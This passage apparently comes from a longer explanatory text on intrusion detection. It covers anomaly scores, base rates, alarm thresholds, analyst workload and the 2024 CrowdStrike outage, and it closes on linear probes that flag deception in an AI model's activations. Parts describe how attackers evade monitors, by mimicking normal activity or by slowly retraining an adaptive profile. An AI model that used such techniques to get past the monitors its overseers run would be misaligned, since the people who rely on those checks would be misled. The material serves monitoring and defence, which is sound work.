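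False-alarm rates varied between programs by several orders of magnitude. They were highest for sendmail, the largest and most complicated program, and for lpr at the University of New Mexico. Warrender and colleagues estimated that a usable detector would need a rate well below 1 in 1,000, since one run of a program often makes about 1,000 system calls and would otherwise set off an alarm almost every time. Their harmless test data for sendmail contained about 35.6 million calls, so a detector would flag about 35,600 places in it at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 356 at 1 in 100,000.

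These false alarm rates can't be compared directly with the detection rates. The researchers counted an attack as detected if the score crossed the threshold at any point during it, but they counted false alarms for each window or call. A detector therefore had many chances to catch each attack, and as many chances to raise a false alarm during a harmless run of similar length.

Results depended more on the program being monitored than on the detection method. Training the hidden Markov model on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods, yet the model was only slightly more accurate on average than the simple list. Treating rare windows as suspicious made the results worse, because a few sequences made up so much of some programs' activity that other normal sequences looked rare. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to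 measure matters more than the method of analysis. If the same is true of AI models, developers should focus more on which activations to record than on which statistical method to use.

### What an anomaly score means

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar an activity is, given the chosen measurements and the period the profile covers. It doesn't measure harm or the probability of an attack. When the accountant opens 45 files, the score is 5 whether the accountant is stealing them or closing the year's books.

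The 1996 results show that the most unfamiliar behavior is not necessarily the most harmful. The forwarding loop, in which two wrongly configured accounts keep sending each other the same message, had six times the mismatch rate of the "decode" attack. The researchers also compared other programs with sendmail's profile to check that the method could distinguish them from sendmail. Ordinary use of ls, which lists files, had a mismatch rate of 8.9%, about twice that of any attack.

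Hofmeyr and colleagues investigated several of the print jobs that had set off false alarms and found something unusual about each one. One came from a computer that lacked a file lpr needed to contact the printing service. In another, somebody had printed a document through a link instead of directly. A third came from a computer with different administrators and a different setup, and a fourth was so large that the disk ran out of space for the log.

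The researchers argue that the missing file and the full disk weren't false alarms, because an administrator would want to know about them. This is reasonable if the detector is meant to find anything wrong with the system. If it is meant to find attacks, they are false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one to discover that it's only a printing problem. The score doesn't show what the unusual activity means for security, a difficulty that Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson later called the semantic gap.

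### How attacks come to look normal

An attack that happens while the detector's makers are recording normal activity becomes part of the profile. If the trace with the extra write call had been in the training data, all four of its windows would have matched the profile, and its mismatch rate would have been zero.

An attack in the training data can also raise a statistical profile's upper limit enough to let even larger attacks go undetected. Suppose the accountant's training records include a ninth day, on which a thief used the account to copy 90 files. The mean rises from 30 to about 37 and the standard deviation from 3 to about 19. With the threshold still at four standard deviations, the upper limit rises from 42 files to 112. The thief can now copy another 90 files without setting off an alarm.

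Hofmeyr and colleagues could easily check their print data for the attack they were studying, because the attack required about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never handled more than 200 in a day. They acknowledged that this didn't rule out other attacks, and that checking is much harder when nobody knows what the attack would look like. Training data from an isolated computer can be cleaner, but it will miss some of what happens in everyday use, so the detector will raise more false alarms later.

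Even a clean profile goes out of date as people change jobs, administrators install updates and programs gain new features. The 1996 method didn't account for this. In the 1999 comparison, every method raised more false alarms on lpr at the University of New Mexico, where the data covered fifteen months, than at MIT, where it covered two weeks. Warrender and colleagues suspected that users and network settings had changed more over the longer period, but didn't test this.

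The obvious remedy is to keep updating the profile. SRI's Emerald system, for example, compared recent activity with a long-term record that could give more weight to newer data. But as Warrender and colleagues point out, this lets an intruder train the detector gradually, the drawback that Axelsson had noted. Suppose the detector recalculates the accountant's limit every evening from the last eight working days, and the thief always stays just below it:

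| Day | Upper limit | Files opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 |
| 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 3 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 78 | 78 |
| 5 | 109 | |

By the fifth day, the thief can copy more than 100 files without triggering an alarm. A profile based on several months would shift much more slowly, but it would take longer to adapt when the accountant's work really changed.

Other attacks look normal from the start. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who uses somebody else's password, since the privileged programs would run as usual. They also expected it to miss attacks in which the intruder seizes a file that a privileged program has just created, before the program can restrict access to it. During such an attack, the program makes its usual system calls unless it runs into an error.

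An intruder who knows how the detector works may also disguise an attack. Wagner and Soto, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), showed that an attacker can make an intrusion resemble normal activity closely enough to evade this kind of detector. Defenders can make this harder by measuring more aspects of each program's behaviour, but each added measurement also makes harmless activity more likely to look unusual.

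## Why rare attacks make most alarms false

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Axelsson explains why with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose a million people take the test, and 1 in 10,000 of them has the disease. The test flags 99 of the 100 sick people but also 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title.

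### Axelsson's calculation

The same reasoning gives a formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real. Let p be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Real alarms make up p × D of all events and false alarms make up (1 − p) × F, so:

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to alarms at an imagined small site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and counted every ten records as one event. The base rate of intrusions is therefore 2 in 100,000 events.

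| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

Missing 30% of the attacks lowers precision by only about eight percentage points. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 harmless events, which still sounds low, cuts precision from two-thirds to one-fiftieth. False alarms have the larger effect because the formula multiplies F by almost 1 and D by the tiny base rate. Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-alarm rate no higher than the base rate for at least half its alarms to be real.

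The security officer learns very little from the absence of an alarm at this base rate. Since 99.998% of events are harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of them correctly.

Axelsson did not expect the problem to go away, because faster computers would produce more audit data and he doubted that attacks would increase at the same rate.

### How published detectors compared

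Axelsson then asked whether any real detector could catch 70% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. He found only three studies with usable results. One, by Helman and Liepins (1993), covered two anomaly detectors that used statistics about each subject's behaviour, and their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. In the 1998 DARPA evaluation, the best signature-based system came close to the requirement, but two other results had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than that system's. With the weaker detectors, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real.

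Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection might have a long way to go, while the outlook for signatures was less clear. This conclusion depends on how he classified two more detectors that came close to the requirement, the rule learner and the hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues had tested on system calls. He wrote that the rule learner was not really an anomaly system. But both detectors learned a program's normal sequences of calls and flagged departures from them, which fits the usual definition of anomaly detection. His sample is therefore weak evidence that anomaly detectors in general raise too many false alarms. It is equally consistent with narrow profiles of single programs working better than broad statistics about behaviour.

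The comparison was also generous to the detectors. Where a study gave a range of results, Axelsson used the best one. He also suspected that the DARPA false-alarm rates were too low because the harmless traffic had hardly changed between training and testing. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson had doubted that even detectors with predetermined rules could meet the requirement. By 2000 he thought that proving they couldn't would take as much work as proving they could.

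Axelsson called his probabilities subjective because there was hardly any data on real intrusions. The DARPA simulation had a similar base rate, with 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, or about 6.5 in 100,000. This doesn't independently support his figure, because he based his assumptions on that evaluation and its organisers chose how many attacks to launch.

He also acknowledged that ten audit records may be the wrong unit. Somebody using a stolen password might leave traces in far more than ten records, which would give a detector more chances to detect the intrusion. Warrender and colleagues' false-alarm rates are per system call or window, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause a false alarm in about 1 in 100 runs of 1,000 calls.

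Changing the unit can make the same detector look much better or worse. Suppose the site groups its million records into 1,000 sessions instead of 100,000 events, and the two intrusions fall in different sessions. A detector that raises one false alarm a day now has a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, but the security officer still gets the same three alarms. Axelsson's advice avoids this problem. He recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions the detector can be expected to find, rather than the number of harmless events.

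### Choosing a threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

High precision isn't enough to make a detector useful, because a detector can achieve it by hardly ever raising an alarm. The choice of threshold should also depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, and Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, both do this by minimising expected cost. If a false alarm costs c, a miss costs m and correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per event is:

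(1 − p) × F × c + p × (1 − D) × m

Loosening the threshold raises both F and D. If F rises by ΔF and D by ΔD, false alarms cost (1 − p) × ΔF × c more, and misses cost p × ΔD × m less. The change is worth making as long as the saving is larger, which means:

ΔD / ΔF > (1 − p)c / (pm)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which flattens as the threshold loosens. The best threshold is where the slope equals the right side.

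With Axelsson's base rate of 0.00002, if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, loosening the threshold is worthwhile only when the detection rate rises by more than about 50,000 times as much as the false alarm rate, so the threshold must be very strict. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio is 0.99998 / (0.00002 × 10,000), or about 5. Another percentage point of false alarms is then worth accepting if it adds more than five percentage points of detection.

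The following made-up detector examines Axelsson's 100,000 events a day. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Setting | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Daily cost if a miss costs 10,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0% | 0 | 2 | 20,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Strict | 70% | 1 | 0.6 | 6,001 | 6,000,001 |
| Medium | 80% | 100 | 0.4 | 4,100 | 4,000,100 |
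| Loose | 95% | 2,000 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Very loose | 98% | 10,000 | 0.04 | 10,400 | 410,000 |
| Alarm on everything | 100% | 99,998 | 0 | 99,998 | 99,998 |

If a miss costs 10,000, the loose setting is cheapest. Only about 1 in 1,000 of its alarms is real, far below the 2% at which Axelsson thought people would stop caring about alarms. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong.

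Ulvila and Gaffney analysed a case in which a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, using a detector modelled on one of the DARPA entrants. If fewer than 6.7 in 100 million attempts to use the system are intrusions, ignoring every alarm costs least. If more than 7.1 in 1,000 are, treating every attempt as an intrusion costs least. The detector helps with the decision only between these base rates. At the DARPA base rate, the best setting catches 72% of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions, so about a quarter of the alarms are real. Because the best setting depends on costs and the base rate, Ulvila and Gaffney reject comparing detectors by the area under the ROC curve.

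They also considered two detectors that make their errors independently. When intrusions are extremely rare, responding only if both raise an alarm has the lowest expected cost. At the DARPA base rate, it is better to respond if either does, and adding a much weaker detector to the first cut the expected cost by almost half.

As the cost of a miss grows, the required slope falls towards zero. In the table, if a miss costs 10 million, examining all 100,000 events gives the lowest total cost. If a miss is so catastrophic that no number of false alarms could outweigh it, the same calculation favours examining every event whenever the detector sometimes misses. This applies to monitors on AI models as well as on networks. The limit is then the number of cases people can examine.

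According to Cárdenas and colleagues, a team that reaches that limit can give false alarms more weight, which makes the best threshold stricter. But if it has to raise that weight until the best setting is never to raise an alarm, they say, the detector isn't good enough for its environment, and the organisation needs more staff or a better detector. Making false alarms easier to handle would also help. If each one took a tenth of the effort, the required slope would fall as much as it would if a miss did ten times the harm.

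The costs and the base rate are hard to estimate, and attackers can influence some of the numbers by attacking more or less often, or by sending harmless traffic designed to set off alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the detector that performs best under the worst conditions an attacker could plausibly create, rather than under average conditions.

### What alarms do to the people who handle them

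The expected-cost calculation assumes that people investigate the two-thousandth alarm of the day as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this, believing that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector if about half its alarms were false, even if there was time to check them all. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research about people who operate power stations, paper mills and large ships.

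A well-known failure seems to fit his prediction. In 2013, attackers installed malicious software on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. However, one case can't establish how often false alarms cause people to ignore real ones.

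Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, and interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most detectors overwhelming. Only five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, though analysts may never learn about many of the misses.

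The 99% in the study's title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these alarms to benign triggers, where the tool correctly finds what its rule describes but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule might report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. The study distinguishes benign triggers from false alarms, where the tool reports a security event that didn't happen.

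The boundary isn't always clear. One analyst had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The signature matched exactly the words it was meant to match, but the analyst considered it a poor signature because it didn't account for context.

In the precision formula, benign triggers count as false alarms because no attack has taken place. Better signatures can prevent many other false alarms, but somebody has to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a client to another company before learning that the client had just bought that company. Differences in how people use the term "false positive" may also explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found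 that analysts did not see false positives as a major problem.

Analysts have their own reasons to pass on doubtful alarms. Some who worked for outside clients told Alahmadi and colleagues that they reported anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. A missed attack may harm the analyst badly, while much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the client. The researchers recruited participants through their contacts, and five of the seven centres were in the UK, so these attitudes may be less common elsewhere.

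Broad signatures add to the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that unspecific rules are a bigger problem for operations centres than gaps in coverage. It also repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting or filtering alerts deal with excess alerts only after poor rules have produced them.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, provide measurements to set beside these opinions. They studied the network alerts of a US supercomputing centre and worked with its analysts to find out what had caused them. These are the results for 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022:

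| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About 0.01% of this centre's alerts are real if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% are if failed attacks count too. Axelsson counted attempts as attacks and assumed two a day. This centre is much larger than his hypothetical site and partly open to the internet, and failed attacks alone caused about 6,800 alerts a day there. On such a network, only successful attacks are still rare.

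Even the 0.01% is a poor guide to the chance that a given alert will reveal a new attack, because three attacks caused all 1,114 alerts, and one of them caused 1,101. In that attack, an intruder got in at 3:42 a.m. through a database account that had no password. The break-in set off no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the intruder used the machine to scan other computers, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. In another of the three attacks, somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which caused one of that day's 24,921 alerts.

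The centre automatically blocked the sources of 45% of alerts, but that left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Yet network alerts led the team to seven of the 11 successful attacks it recorded between 2018 and 2022. This is some evidence against Axelsson's view that people will ignore a detector once half its alarms are false. The other four attacks involved compromised accounts, and the team learned of them from users or other sources. Yang and colleagues had data from only one centre and no alerts from software on individual computers, so the workload and the attacks missed may be quite different elsewhere.

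Analysts who examine every alarm will still misjudge some. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of an operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their answers correctly. Suppose an analyst is 83% accurate on both real and harmless alarms, and receives 1,000 alarms of which one is real. The analyst will escalate about 170 harmless alarms and has a 17% chance of dismissing the attack.

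## What defenders deployed in practice

By 2010, researchers had worked on anomaly detection for more than twenty years, yet organisations protected their networks almost exclusively with signatures. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who had built network monitors themselves, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning was already good at recommending products, reading printed text and filtering spam, but it had done much less for people looking for attacks.

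### Why networks kept using signatures

Sommer and Paxson gave five reasons, starting with the harm that mistakes cause. An online shop loses almost nothing when it recommends a book that the customer doesn't want. A network detector's false alarms use up analysts' time, and a single missed attack may let an intruder take over the organisation's computers.

Training data is also scarce. Developers can train a spam filter on millions of messages that people have marked as junk, but most organisations have few confirmed attacks on record and hesitate to share their traffic because it contains private information. Many researchers were therefore still using the simulated traffic from the DARPA evaluations, or data derived from it, about ten years after Lincoln Laboratory produced it.

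An anomaly detector's alarms are hard to interpret because unusual activity is not necessarily an attack, a problem called the semantic gap. Suppose a detector flags an office computer that has begun exchanging large files with hundreds of strangers. The traffic would look the same at a university, which might allow it, as at a bank, which might forbid it.

Ordinary traffic also varies widely in data volume, connection length and mix of applications, sometimes within minutes and for harmless reasons. Daily totals are steadier, but they can hide an attack. If an office sends out 100 gigabytes on a typical day, with a standard deviation of 10, a thief who copies 1 gigabyte of customer records moves the total by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

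Researchers had no good way to evaluate their detectors. Excellent results on simulated or outdated traffic did not show how a detector would perform on a working network or against attackers who had studied the detector.

Most of these difficulties affect signatures too. A false alarm from a signature takes just as long to investigate, and the false alarms about database attacks that were set off by sales of a side table came from a signature. The main advantage of a signature over an anomaly score is that its author had a particular attack in mind, so an analyst who gets the alarm knows what to look for.

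Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, introduces a review of ten years of papers from leading security conferences. The reviewers found that researchers still trained detectors on unrepresentative or wrongly labelled data, compared them with unsuitable alternatives, and overlooked how rare attacks are. Biggio adds that security data goes out of date unusually fast because software changes and attackers keep looking for ways past the detector. He concludes that machine learning is much harder to apply in security than published results suggest. The review covers academic papers, though, and commercial developers may have avoided some of these mistakes.

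### Does anomaly detection find new attacks?

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training examples than things that don't. A shop's software can easily suggest books similar to those a customer has bought, but finding a purchase that makes no sense for that customer is much harder. They therefore thought machine learning was better suited to detecting variants of known attacks than wholly new ones, provided developers can train it on both attacks and harmless traffic. Textbooks, by contrast, usually describe finding novel attacks as the great strength of anomaly detection.

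A made-up example shows how both can be partly right. Suppose office computers contact 2 to 10 other machines a minute, while computers infected with known worms contact 200 to 500. A classifier trained on both groups might raise an alarm above 100 contacts a minute, while an anomaly detector trained only on the office computers might raise one above 10.

| New activity | Machines contacted per minute | Classifier | Anomaly detector |
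|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worm | 300 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Slow worm | 40 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Backup server installed last night | 60 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Thief sending files to one address | 3 | No alarm | No alarm |

The fast worm is new, but the classifier catches it because it behaves like earlier worms. Only the anomaly detector catches the slow worm, but it also flags the backup server, which looks even more suspicious than the worm. Neither catches the thief, because the developers didn't measure anything that would reveal the theft.

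In the tests on system calls, the detectors caught most attacks without having trained on any, which gives the textbook view some support. But the researchers knew about the attacks when they decided what to measure, or at least when they set the thresholds. The tests therefore show that an anomaly detector needs no examples of an attack in its training data, which is a weaker result than finding attacks its makers did not anticipate.

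The DARPA results fit Sommer and Paxson's claim better. The system that learned its rules from labelled attacks detected new attacks poorly unless they left traces similar to those of old ones. But that system was a classifier, so its failure doesn't show that an anomaly detector would have missed the same attacks.

The disagreement is mainly about harmless activity. In the "closed world" of Sommer and Paxson's title, the training data covers everything normal, so anything else must be an attack. Sendmail comes close to this, because its profile of normal behaviour soon stopped growing almost entirely. A large organisation's traffic never comes close, because people keep installing software, hiring staff and finding new uses for old machines. An anomaly detector can flag a new attack in either setting, but in the organisation's traffic it will also flag a lot of harmless new activity.

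### Alternatives to file signatures and broad profiles

Defenders have used several methods that need neither the exact bytes of an attack nor a profile of a whole network, but each requires people to know something else beforehand.

**Classifiers trained on malicious and harmless samples.** Unlike the network owners Sommer and Paxson describe, antivirus companies have large collections of both malicious and harmless files. They can train a classifier on properties of these files, such as which system functions a program uses and whether part of its code is scrambled. Nobody has to know which bytes identify a virus, but the samples need correct labels. The classifier may catch a new member of a known family that matches no signature. It is likely to miss malicious files that look like the harmless samples, including files that an attacker has adjusted until they pass.

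These classifiers can do better in a laboratory than in use. If researchers divide their samples at random, some of the training files will be newer than the test files, so the classifier learns from attacks that hadn't happened when the test files appeared. It is fairer to train the classifier on files collected before a certain date and test it on later ones, much as Holm tested old Snort rules on newer attacks. Biggio also wants developers to simulate attacks on their own classifier, both by disguising malicious files and by corrupting its training data, because records of past attacks can't cover these possibilities.

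**Rules about behaviour.** A rule can describe what a program does instead of the bytes it contains. For example, a word processor seldom has a good reason to start a command-line tool that downloads and runs another program, but a malicious document may make it do so. A rule against this sequence can catch a document that nobody has analysed, and changing the document's bytes won't evade it. Whoever writes the rule has to know the technique, and the rule will miss attacks that use a different one. It may also flag legitimate software that behaves the same way.

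The US security company CrowdStrike uses such rules in Falcon, a product that monitors individual computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) explains that engineers fill in a template to specify which behaviour the software should observe, detect or prevent. One template covers named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and attackers can abuse. The software looks for matches using regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike calls the rules "behavioral heuristics" and distinguishes them from its machine-learning models, but they work much like signatures because people describe suspicious activity and software searches for matches.

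**Narrow anomaly detectors.** Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers keep anomaly detectors narrow in scope and understand clearly which attacks a detector should find and why it would find them. For example, a detector that monitors a single web form might learn that the field for a year of birth always contains four digits. If somebody sends 300 characters of database commands in that field, the detector raises an alarm that an analyst can easily interpret, and few customers will cause one by accident. To build the detector, developers need a record of harmless requests and a measurement that an attack would change. The detector will miss a thief who logs in with a stolen password and enters an ordinary year.

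**Specification-based detection.** People can also write down what a program is supposed to do, instead of learning what it usually does. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) describes how researchers at the University of California, Davis, wrote such specifications for programs with special privileges, based on each program's function, the system's security policy and general security concepts. A monitor then compared the program's recorded actions with its specification and reported any violation. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt set out the approach more formally in a 1997 paper.

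A specification for the printing program lpr might let it read the document the user wants to print and write only to the print queue and its own log. An attack that makes lpr overwrite another file would violate the specification, even if nobody knew about the weakness it exploited. An unusually large print job would not violate it, although such a job set off a false alarm in Hofmeyr and colleagues' anomaly detector. The specification therefore avoids alarms about behaviour that is rare but intended.

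Ko reports that the prototype detected several known attacks instantly. A harder test would use attacks discovered after the researchers had finished the specifications. The method requires somebody to understand each program well enough to describe everything it should be able to do, which is difficult for software that another company wrote. It misses any attack that stays within the specification, such as using a stolen account to print confidential documents.

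An organisation can block every program that isn't on an approved list. The list may identify programs by their maker's digital signature or by a hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if any byte does. This prevents a new virus from running as a separate program, even if no analyst has seen it. Administrators have to know every program people need, and they have to update a list of hashes whenever one of those programs changes. This is manageable for a cash register that runs the same few programs for years, but much harder for a software developer's laptop, where new programs appear every day. The list doesn't protect against an approved program that contains a weakness or a hidden back door, or that an intruder misuses.

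### Rapid updates and the CrowdStrike failure

Signatures and behaviour rules go out of date, so vendors keep writing new ones for newly discovered attacks and sending them to customers. Monthly updates were typical when Kephart described the process, but by 2024 CrowdStrike was sending 10 to 12 a day, according to its senior vice president Adam Meyers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024). Meyers says in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) that one reason for such frequent updates is that attackers are taking less and less time to get from their first entry to stealing data or doing other damage.

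Distributing rules quickly also means that a faulty one can harm customers quickly. Kephart had worried about faulty updates that cause false alarms for many customers at once. A CrowdStrike update on 19 July 2024 caused more serious harm by crashing the computers it was supposed to protect.

The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike released its template for detecting abuse of named pipes. The template defined 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the last field, because a wildcard accepts anything, so the software didn't need to read a value there. All the rules CrowdStrike used in its tests and the first four it sent to customers had this wildcard.

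One of the two rules in the July update required a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the rule because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. When the software on a customer's computer next tried to apply the rule, it read past the end of the list into memory that it shouldn't have accessed, which caused an error that the software couldn't handle. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error also crashed Windows.

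CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected about 8.5 million Windows devices in those 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) describes the result as potentially one of the largest IT outages in history. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) also lists banks, government agencies and public safety systems among those disrupted. One of the agencies was CISA, which helps protect other US agencies from cyberattacks.

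Some of the best independent evidence of the outage's effects is about hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet monitoring of hospital systems and found disruptions at 759 US hospitals. These affected nearly 1,100 services, but 631 were either nonclinical or impossible to categorise. The study did not measure how many patients the outage harmed.

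Withdrawing the update didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Technicians began by fixing them manually, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July the number of Windows computers connected to its service was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

CrowdStrike already had a safer, staged process for releasing software. Its machine-learning models reach customers only as part of a new version of Falcon, which the company tests on its own computers and then with early adopters before general release. Customers can also stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike skipped these stages for the behaviour rules and, as Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security, sent them to all customers in one session. It had relied on its automated checks, its earlier test of the template and the success of the previous rules.

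After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing the rules in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. It also corrected the number of values and made the software check that a value exists before reading it. Each stage of a release delays protection for most customers. If a company sends a rule to 1% of computers, then to another 10%, and then to the rest, waiting six hours between stages, 89% of computers go without the rule for twelve hours. The July fault would probably have shown up much sooner, since computers crashed the next time they used the feature the rule monitored. Even a short trial on a few computers could have prevented most of the damage. A rule that causes too many false alarms might need a longer trial, because some harmless activities happen only once a day or once a month.

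Members of Congress also asked whether the software needed to run in the kernel. Meyers replied that running there was the most effective way to monitor a computer and to stop attackers from disabling the monitor, but he didn't claim it was the only way. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, but that much work remains. A monitor with less access is less likely to crash the whole computer, but it may also detect less and be easier to switch off.

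### What still gets through

Machine learning has joined signatures in commercial products without replacing them. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs learned models on each computer, but the company's engineers still write enough rules to fill several thousand updates a year. This is only one company's product, and the number of updates doesn't measure how many attacks the rules catch or how many the models would have caught without them. Security operations centres also still depend on rules. *Ruling the Unruly*, a 2025 paper, is about helping them write rules that cause fewer unnecessary alerts.

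The change in what the rules describe may matter more, because attackers gain less by rewriting a virus once defenders look for suspicious behaviour as well as suspicious files. An attacker can respond by not using a virus at all. They can log in with a stolen password, explore the network with the commands that administrators use, compress files with an ordinary program and send them out through a cloud storage service. Security specialists call this "living off the land".

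Such an attack defeats several of the methods above because it uses only permitted programs, contains no malicious file for a signature or file classifier to find, and stays within what the programs' specifications allow. A rule about behaviour can still help if the intruder uses the programs in a distinctive order, but a broad rule against administrative commands would flag the administrators every day.

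In February 2024, US security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of critical infrastructure organisations and relied heavily on legitimate tools and valid accounts. It had kept its access to some of those networks for at least five years.

According to Meyers, attackers increasingly rely on techniques that evade detection, including stolen identities, insiders and compromised suppliers. His company sells protection against all of these, so his account needs independent support. There is a little from the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, where all four of the successful attacks that network alerts didn't reveal involved compromised accounts. But four attacks at one centre are too few to show whether such attacks are becoming more common.

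The case for anomaly detection is strongest when an attacker uses a stolen account, because the attacker probably behaves differently from the account's owner. SRI hoped to catch similar masqueraders with user profiles. In guidance published with their report on Volt Typhoon, the US agencies and their foreign partners advised organisations to record the normal activity of their accounts, tools and networks so that they can spot departures from it.

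Administrators' accounts are the ones intruders most want, and they are also among the hardest to profile. Administrators have access to the whole network, and their work is irregular because they deal with whatever has just gone wrong. When a server fails at 3 a.m., an administrator may behave much like an intruder with a stolen password, logging in from home, connecting to machines he hasn't used for a year and copying a large database to another location to protect it.

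## Checking a model for a list of concepts

Developers who run an AI model on their own hardware can save the activations that led to each answer. This record is more detailed than a log of commands, which can't show whether an administrator is protecting a database or stealing it. In a listed-concept check, the developers search the saved activations for concepts they chose in advance.

### From a concept to an alarm

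To check a model for deception, developers first have to define deception precisely enough to label examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) settled on "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They count a model as believing something if, for example, the conversation contains clear evidence for it, or the model says it when not pressured to say otherwise. Their definition excludes statements that are true but misleading.

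Next, the developers collect contrasting examples. They might ask a model a thousand factual questions, once telling it to be honest and once telling it to lie. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without either instruction, since otherwise some of the "lies" would be mistakes. They run the model on every example and record its activations, usually at one layer, either at a particular word or averaged over the whole answer.

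Each example is now a list of numbers, x, often several thousand long. A linear probe turns the list into a single score:

score = w·x + b

Here w contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant, b. One simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations of the honest answers from those of the deceptive ones. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) in deceptive answers and (1, 2) in honest ones. The weights are then (2, −1), and setting b to −2.5 gives a score of zero halfway between the two averages. A new answer with activations (4, 2) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, and one with activations (1.5, 2) scores −1.5.

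Many researchers use logistic regression instead. It adjusts w and b to minimise the average of this penalty over all the examples, where y is 1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one:

log(1 + e^(−y × score))

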